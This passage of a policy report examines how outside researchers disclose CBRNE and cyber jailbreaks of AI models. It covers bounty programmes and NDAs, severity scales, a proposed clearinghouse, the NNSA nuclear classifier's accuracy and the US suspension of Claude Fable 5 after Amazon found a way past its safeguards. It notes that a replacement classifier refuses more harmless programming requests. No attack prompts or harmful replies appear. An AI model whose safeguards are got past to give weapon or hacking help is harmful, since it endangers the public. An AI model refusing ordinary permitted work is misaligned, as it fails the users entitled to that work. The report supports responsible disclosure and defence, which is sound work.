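As a third route, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form on which anyone can report a universal jailbreak related to biological threats. For other jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives an email address, and the company's page for security flaws gave another in May 2026. These channels are open to researchers outside the bounties, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that such researchers have nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely.

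Their argument about the word "safely" is stronger. Anthropic's promise not to sue covers flaws in its computer systems, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but makes no such promise on the page with the jailbreak form.

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Google has explained why it excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounties at more length than any other developer. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, so the company can't easily apply its rule that the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. And a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may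 be impossible. When Google launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, it still left jailbreaks out because it did not consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports.

The first reason doesn't work for weapons, because the person in the session is the one who may do the harm. The other two are fair, but OpenAI and Anthropic partly address them by paying only for universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed test. OpenAI adopted this approach about a year after it refused to pay for jailbreaks, giving much the same reason as Google.

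Cost is a better argument for Google than any of the three. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks across five CBRNE and cyber areas. A method counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. FAR.AI found 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 for a working one. If Google had paid $25,000 for each, the bill would have been over $6 million. A bounty of that size makes sense only once a developer has dealt with the cheap jailbreaks. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. That doesn't show that bounties made those models stronger, because their developers may have invested more in safeguards of every kind.

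Google asks users to report bad content inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a legal form warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the jailbreak method, so a developer reading the report would see one bad answer but might not learn how to prevent similar ones.

Other developers offer less. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) found no bounty at DeepSeek and one at Meta that covered only privacy and security issues. xAI tells people to email its safety team about jailbreaks and handles those reports separately from its paid bounty.

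| Developer and route | Subject | Who can report | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, public form | Biology | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber | Anyone | None | No NDA; agreed timing |
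| Google, feedback in the product | Any bad content | Any user | None | None stated |
| xAI, safety email address | Any jailbreak | Anyone | None | None stated |

No paid programme would fit the university team with two pages about a toxic chemical, because OpenAI and Anthropic both ask about biology. If the chatbot was Claude, the team could use the general email address. In its first message, the team could sensibly give the model version, the date, the kind of hazard and how often the method worked, and ask for a secure way to send the rest. Anthropic wants enough detail to replicate the problem, so the team will eventually have to describe the method. It can withhold the transcript, since the developer can produce its own copy, and so avoid exporting a text that nobody on the team can assess.

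Before any member joins a bounty programme, the team should also decide whether it wants to publish. Once a tester submits a jailbreak to a programme with an NDA, the team may need the developer's consent to include it in a paper.

### The complaint against the current system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have more direct experience than most critics. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several model families. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They would benefit personally from better reporting channels, but they also know what happens to people who use the current ones.

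Their main objection is that the NDAs have no end date. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally keep quiet for a few months while the company fixes the flaw, then publish. Under the biology bounties, a tester may have to keep quiet permanently. According to OpenAI's announcements for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the NDA covers prompts, replies, findings and communications, so a tester who thinks the company handled a report badly can't easily say so in public.

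The NDAs also give testers no clear permission to warn other developers. If a universal jailbreak works on both Claude and Gemini, a tester who submits it to Anthropic needs Anthropic's consent to tell Google. This is odd because, in its policy on ordinary security flaws, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared flaw to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports.

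Developers also grade the reports, often using rubrics outsiders can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave reports that developers listen to him, but even with his contacts, they dispute the severity and set their own timetable for a fix. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's public safety bounty. The program had rewarded only six reports when the post appeared, and outsiders could not tell whether this was because the products were strong or because the judging was strict.

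The most worrying case is a report that received only an automated response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of several replies, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may fear creating a record that could later help someone sue them for negligence. They have no evidence that this was xAI's motive, and an overworked safety team would explain the silence just as well. Whatever the reason, a tester who hears nothing can't tell whether the danger remains. In July 2026, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5.

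Testers invited by a developer can do much better. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began on 26 October. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The corrected variant refused every request on the test. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its report on 2 December.

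The gap was in one layer of protection, since the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio also had early access and a known contact, which an outsider with a public account lacks. Still, the case shows that a biology finding can go from private report to fix to publication within about five weeks, and that the publication can leave out the dangerous text.

### The case for confidentiality

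Publishing a software flaw does some good even after the company has fixed it, because customers learn that they need to install the update and other programmers learn to avoid the mistake. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it wants its models to help people find ordinary software flaws. The public gains much less from the details of a biology jailbreak because no software update protects people from a biological weapon, and those details are still just as useful to an attacker.

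Fixing a jailbreak is also less final than fixing a hole in ordinary software, which a programmer can close and then test. A developer that blocks one form of a jailbreak may leave a similar form working, and the published original would show an attacker where to begin. The same method might also work on another company's model, or on open weights that nobody can repair. If Google is right that the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite, calling one "resolved", as Anthropic's NDA does, gives less assurance than the word suggests.

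An embargo of a few months suits software flaws because most users will have updated by the time it ends, but it does little for weapons information, which doesn't expire in the same way. The developer's test questions can also be hazardous, because specialists chose them to represent the knowledge that matters most. Without an NDA, a developer might not share its questions or a copy of its classifiers with outsiders, and the tests would be worse.

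These are strong reasons to keep the model's replies and the test questions secret indefinitely, and to keep the method secret for as long as it works on any important model. They don't justify forbidding a tester from saying that they found a universal jailbreak in March and the company took four months to fix it. They are also a poor reason to stop a tester from warning a second developer. Each extra recipient makes a leak somewhat more likely, but attackers can already switch to whichever model is weakest, so leaving that model unrepaired is probably the greater risk.

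Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened its cyber programme because of outside pressure, and that the severity of the risk doesn't explain why its biology programme remains closed. The timing supports them on the first point, since the cyber programme followed the government's action. But they give too little weight to the difference between biology and cyber. Even without pressure over cyber, Anthropic would have good reason to write stricter terms for biology, though not as strict as the present ones.

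### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

An agreed severity scale would make it harder for developers to play down a jailbreak report. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in early July 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among its partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

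The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is another name for uplift, measured against the tools available at the time of grading.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks the same method works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

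The grader adds the four scores to find the band. If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, whatever the other scores. Otherwise, the grader can raise the band, for example when there is no quick fix, but can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises examples in which a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a well-known database attack, taken from common tutorials, is CJS-0.

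Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how a jailbreak's score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and score CJS-0.

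Google (2023) had already used a simple version of this rule by excluding answers to harmful questions if the answer was available online. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that the baseline is unstable in computer security because an advanced capability can soon become ordinary defensive practice.

The forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber. It uses four similar measures, each scored from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other three, so an easy, widely known jailbreak can't get a high rating if it adds little capability. The forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on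 version 1.0 in the meantime.

### Would the scale work for biology or chemistry?

Discoverability would carry over almost unchanged, because it concerns the jailbreak and not the weapon. However, a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on this axis, so a developer can lower a jailbreak's severity score by making the tester sign an NDA, even though the model remains just as vulnerable.

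Breadth would need only a small change. A biological or chemical project has many stages, and a jailbreak that works at all of them is worse than one that works at a single stage. The bounties roughly measure this with their lists of questions. But a narrow jailbreak could still be very serious if it gave someone the solution to the one problem holding a project back. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the score for a single exceptionally severe output, and a biology scale would need the same provision.

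Ease of weaponization is a worse fit. A cyberattack happens on computers, so the model may be able to do nearly everything needed to turn a method into a working attack. In biology or chemistry, someone still has to obtain materials and do the physical work, which the volunteers in the laboratory trial found very hard with or without AI. A biology scale could keep the part of the axis about skill with language models and assess the practical obstacles separately.

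Capability gain is the most important axis and the hardest to transfer from software vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. Once scanners could detect Log4Shell, defenders could find and repair vulnerable systems, so the lower score reflected less danger. If someone posted a working method for making a pathogen, a jailbreak that revealed the same method would also score lower, even though the pathogen would be just as dangerous and more people would know how to make it.

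According to Tom's Hardware, the forum's framework counts less protected language models among the alternatives an attacker already has. Under such a rule, a developer could rate a biology jailbreak at zero because a competitor's model answers the same questions. If every developer did this, they could all have serious failures without any being scored as serious. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI uses in its Preparedness Framework, would prevent this.

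Another mismatch is that the draft gives its top score for capability gain to output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work, while the lower biology thresholds at both OpenAI and Anthropic concern people with little training. A biology scale should therefore be able to give a high score for help to novices. Output is also harder to check in biology. A security researcher can run attack code on a spare computer, but a biologist can't safely do the equivalent, so the score would depend on specialists' opinions.

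Neither scale counts how many developers a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a separate bounty programme that covers several companies' models, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 and gives a quarter of the weight to the share of vendors affected, counting up to five. A jailbreak that works on all five vendors scores two points higher than one that works on a single vendor (10 × 0.25 × 0.8), if the other terms are equal. This would be a useful addition for biology, because if only one company fixes a jailbreak that works everywhere, an attacker can still use it on another company's model, and the people they target are no safer.

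0DIN also pays for such reports, so it is already a kind of outside channel for reporting jailbreaks. But its *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, a small fraction of what the biology bounties pay.

### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. A tester would still have to keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could warn governments and other affected developers. This is the best of their proposals, because a developer could adopt it immediately and lose almost none of the protection that confidentiality provides. Google's staff already summarise their policy on the flaws they do accept as "we buy bugs, not silence". A general description might occasionally reveal too much, so the developer should have a short period to ask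 for cuts, but no veto over criticism.

They also want programmes to stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI's July change met the first request before they published, but not the second.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers should also publish their grading rubrics, in enough detail for a specialist to judge whether a submission qualifies. They suggest drawing on standards such as BioTIER, which SecureBio used in its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. Ideally, a tester could appeal to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in published statistics. A very detailed rubric for biology could direct attackers to the most useful information. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing the levels and the criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, while keeping the questions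 private.

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. This could solve much of the problem of warning other developers, without involving the tester. But outsiders don't know how much the members use the arrangement, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for published figures. It also doesn't help the users of a developer that hasn't joined.

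Their most ambitious idea is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would check the submitter's identity, grade the report with outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the tester publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release figures on how long each fix took.

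In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that the tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

A clearinghouse that handled CBRNE jailbreaks would face problems that CERT/CC has never faced on this scale. It would hold the best working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it a target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. Its reviewers would need expertise in weapons, and a nuclear report might contain information that only people with security clearances may assess. If developers funded it, it might hesitate to criticise them. An embargo that ends automatically would be reasonable for the fact of the finding and the date of the fix, but not for the model's dangerous replies.

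Most of these problems would be smaller if the clearinghouse never stored the models' replies. It could store the method in encrypted form, record the kind of hazard and the models affected, and let each developer reproduce the output on its own systems. A specialist would still have to see some of the output whenever a tester and a developer disagreed about severity. A sensible first version would therefore take biology and chemistry reports, send anything nuclear to the government, and concentrate on delivering warnings and recording when each developer answered. Even that would have helped Barton-Cooper in October 2025, because a third party would have had a dated record that xAI received his report and did not answer it.

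## Government testing and government action on jailbreak reports

A tester whose report goes unanswered can also take it to a government. Several public bodies in the United States and Britain test models for CBRNE risks, and they differ in the subjects they cover and their secrecy rules. Governments can also act on jailbreak reports, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model three days after release. That jailbreak concerned hacking, not weapons, but the case is relevant to anyone with a CBRNE finding.

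### Who tests what

CAISI runs the unclassified tests, mainly on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It tests American and adversaries' models, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The Action Plan also gives CAISI the lead on radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, but it can do little testing of nuclear weapons risks with unclassified material.

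Unclassified results are not necessarily public, and the developer may be the one to announce what CAISI found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of a government opinion, and it includes no scores.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, tests for nuclear and radiological risks in much greater secrecy. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret cloud environment in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company did not disclose the findings. Six months after the tests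 began, President Biden's national-security memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

There is good reason for the secrecy, because an adversary could learn what to ask from a list of the nuclear questions that a model answered well. But the public can't tell whether the NNSA found something alarming, found nothing, or asked the wrong questions.

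Britain's AI Security Institute has published findings about groups of models, such as its December 2025 report on protocols for making viruses and bacteria. It also tests individual models before release. It helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the company gives one combined result for the institute, the US government and several private testers, so a reader can't tell what the British testers tried or how long they spent.

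### How the nuclear classifier works

The NNSA's secret testing led to a classifier that outsiders can partly evaluate. Anthropic, which built it with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, described it in 2025. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude and used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators, the signs of a worrying conversation. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a real-time classifier.

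Testing the classifier was harder because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated more from them, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the conversations through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

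The school could do the same if an outside exam board set its papers. Because the board won't share next week's exam and the school won't share its pupils' chats, the board gives the school a list of warning signs. The school then writes 300 imaginary chats, and the board checks whether the school's filter caught the cheats.

The classifier labeled 96.2% of conversations correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged, then corrected this to harmful conversations that it had missed. The difference matters because missing someone who wants a bomb could do far more harm than wrongly flagging a physics student.

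### What the 96% figure leaves unknown

The three percentages are enough to work out what the test contained. The classifier made no mistakes on harmless conversations, so all its errors were missed harmful ones. If h is the share of harmful conversations in the test, then:

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the test conversations were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare, and presumably nearly all of them come from students, journalists and curious people.

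If the test had about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate still runs up to 4.5%. Even a much lower rate would matter in practice. In a hypothetical example, users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. False alarms can easily outnumber correct flags whenever harmful conversations are rare.

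The classifier raises some false alarms on real traffic. Anthropic found that it had flagged conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in discussing events in the Middle East. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations but has not published error rates for them. The miss rate would be especially hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went unnoticed.

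Anthropic's best evidence from actual use is that the classifier caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is more convincing than a test on invented prompts. But the red-teamers deliberately used concerning prompts, and a person with something to hide would be more careful. This evidence also doesn't show how well the classifier works against jailbreaks.

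A more basic doubt is that the NNSA based its list of indicators on a year of questioning Claude, which may have learned little about weapons beyond what is public. If so, even good questions would have drawn out little, and a year without a serious leak wouldn't show that the NNSA had covered the dangers. The later test couldn't expose a gap in the list either, because its invented conversations were based on the NNSA's own examples. Outsiders can't compare the list with what the NNSA knows, because much of that is classified.

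Anthropic answers that models are becoming more capable and that companies can already take useful steps. This is a good argument for building the classifier, which looks for people who seem to want a weapon and so could be useful even if the current model would only give them nonsense. The argument does not resolve the doubt about the evidence, because the 96% figure shows that the classifier learned to apply the NNSA's list to fairly clear examples but gives almost no information about how much nuclear help a determined person could get from Claude.

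Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Developers that adopt it should still test it on their own traffic, since their users may ask about nuclear subjects differently.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly concerns computer security and does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

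Section 2(d) gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that organisations didn't duplicate work. It would also find and confirm vulnerabilities itself, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

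The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive vulnerabilities and rank them by priority.

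GOLD EAGLE handles flaws in ordinary software, which AI may help to find. The order does not assign it to receive reports about the safeguards on AI models, so it is not the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed. Its methods also would not suit a biology jailbreak, since it works by distributing software patches.

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so an outside tester may never learn the threshold.

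The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, contrasts this with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". But the clause only limits what officials can do under section 3, and ten days later they used a different law to restrict a model.

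### Fable 5 is released and withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, testers had spent thousands of hours on those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company warned at launch that it could not make the model completely resistant to narrower jailbreaks.

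On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that users could jailbreak the new models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later said that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

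It is still unclear why Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, ran the test. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss it. Fortune (2026) adds that nobody outside the companies knows when Amazon first contacted Anthropic about the problem. If Amazon went to the government first, Anthropic had no chance to fix the jailbreak before officials became alarmed.

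Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that evening, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

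Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

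CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and quick warning of significant jailbreaks.

### Two accounts of the same week

The two sides agree on most of the dates but disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people on one side or the other.

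| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Was the jailbreak serious? | No, it was narrow, and weaker models could do the same | Yes, it unlocked dangerous hacking abilities |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No | Yes, it would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model |
| Had the government accepted the release? | Yes, it gave explicit approval | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway |
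| What evidence did Anthropic receive? | At first, only a verbal account of the jailbreak, and a letter without specifics | A trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and officials asked for a fix |
| Was Chinese access a reason? | Officials never raised it when discussing the jailbreak | Partly, according to an unnamed source |

On the jailbreak's seriousness, Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. In her view, the model had given the kind of help that people defending computer systems need.

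This evidence isn't independent, though, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to share the report with Moussouris. Fortune (2026) reports that the argument about other models did not persuade officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser, maintained that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). But he was assuming that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, which Anthropic denied. The government hasn't published evidence that would settle the matter, so Anthropic has the better case on the public record.

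The alleged refusal is harder to judge. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, while a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be true if Amodei refused to take the model down that afternoon but was willing to keep discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic's claim of explicit approval also goes further than an earlier account from a source close to the company, who told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

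Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for Pentagon contractors, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the suspension was related to this dispute. Outsiders can't check his denial because the government never published its order or its reasons.

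### The law behind the suspension

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never sent one as broad as this, which covered every foreign national in the world.

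If this is the right explanation, the government used a power tied to weapons of mass destruction to deal with a jailbreak about hacking. It could justify using that power much more easily if a jailbreak produced help with a biological or chemical weapon. A tester with such a finding should assume that the government could suspend the model, even if the tester only wants the developer to fix the problem.

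The suspension also seems to conflict with the June order's promise of no licensing. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". A developer that expects this treatment may become less willing to tell the government about weaknesses in its models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave a similar warning. Because CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, the government could end up knowing less about jailbreaks, including those that concern weapons.

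Anthropic argued that a government should be able to block a model through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That standard is reasonable, and it matters even more for CBRNE. If a universal jailbreak gave ordinary users real help with a pathogen, waiting several weeks for a full investigation could be a terrible mistake. A government needs the power to act quickly in such a case, but it should decide beforehand what evidence is enough and tell the developer what that evidence is.

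### Changes since September

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other measures, the companies agreed to monitor their models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord brings biology and chemistry back into White House policy on AI models, although Trump described the approach as "self-policing". On 4 October, he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

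Members of Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also considered ways for banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure operators to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. These options were for infrastructure operators, but an outside tester who reports a biology jailbreak needs similar protection.

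### Telling a government about a CBRNE finding

Amazon's report reached the Treasury Secretary on a Thursday, and by Friday night nobody could use the model. An unknown researcher is unlikely to get such a fast response. Once a report reaches an official, the tester can't control who else sees it or what the government does with it.

It usually makes sense for a tester to report a jailbreak to the developer first, keep a dated record, and go to the government if the developer doesn't answer or won't act. If the tester has good evidence of a universal jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon, there is a strong case for telling both at once. For biology and chemistry, the natural contact is CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. For anything nuclear, the tester should start by sending the Energy Department a question, without a transcript.

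A jailbreak report should make clear how broad the jailbreak is. A tester who got only one dangerous reply, for example, should say so. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether Amazon had found a small gap or a way to reach everything the model could do.

The report should also say whether anyone has compared the model with others. This comparison was central to Anthropic's defence, but it is much riskier in CBRNE work. Anthropic could ask eight models to write the same small piece of attack code without much danger, whereas asking eight models for the same help with a pathogen could produce eight dangerous documents. The tester should normally leave the comparison to the developer or a government institute, and say that nobody has made it yet.

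A suspension can also disrupt the tester's own work. If the government barred foreign nationals from a model again, the British co-author on the university team would lose access immediately, and the American members might lose it too. When the model came back, a new classifier might block the method and prevent the team from repeating its test. The team should therefore complete its tests and records before reporting anything.

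No chemist has read the team's two pages about a toxic chemical. The team can tell CAISI that a public chatbot produced a detailed reply on a subject its safeguards should cover, and that nobody has yet assessed whether the reply is accurate or concerns a weapon. It should not write that the chatbot explains how to make a chemical weapon, because an official might act on that claim before a chemist has checked it.

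## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Nobody can take back a published paper, whereas a tester who has reported a jailbreak can still correct the report or ask the recipient to delete a file. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every release decision for the MLCommons benchmark as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than its expected harm in a typical case.

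The decision is easier if the tester considers each part of the study separately, because most parts would be of little use to an attacker. Roughly from least to most sensitive, the parts are the fact that a safeguard failed, the pooled success rates, the rates for each system and hazard, the family of attack, the prompts, and the model's replies.

### What readers and attackers gain from each part

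The fact that a safeguard failed is nearly always worth publishing. Users and regulators learn not to rely on it, and other testers learn where to look. The news may also encourage someone to try an attack, a risk Bostrom calls an idea hazard. But FAR.AI has already reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks for some public models, so one more report adds little encouragement. A tester should hesitate mainly when nobody had thought that kind of failure possible.

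A pooled rate averages the results over several systems or hazards. It shows readers how common the problem is, and an attacker can't use it to choose a model. It is also less useful to honest readers, since one bad system may account for all the failures.

Publishing rates for each system and hazard puts pressure on the developers with the worst results and helps governments decide which models to examine first, but it also helps attackers choose which model to ask about which weapon. Once the developer fixes the problem, this information becomes less useful to attackers if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not if anyone can download it.

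Naming the attack family, for example by its category in a published taxonomy, lets other developers check models the tester never tried. It also saves an attacker some searching, and how much depends on what else the paper includes. Tables that pair systems with hazards, or attack families with hazards, are fairly coarse. But a table that shows which attack works on which system for which weapon is close to a set of instructions, so the tester has to consider the details together as well as separately.

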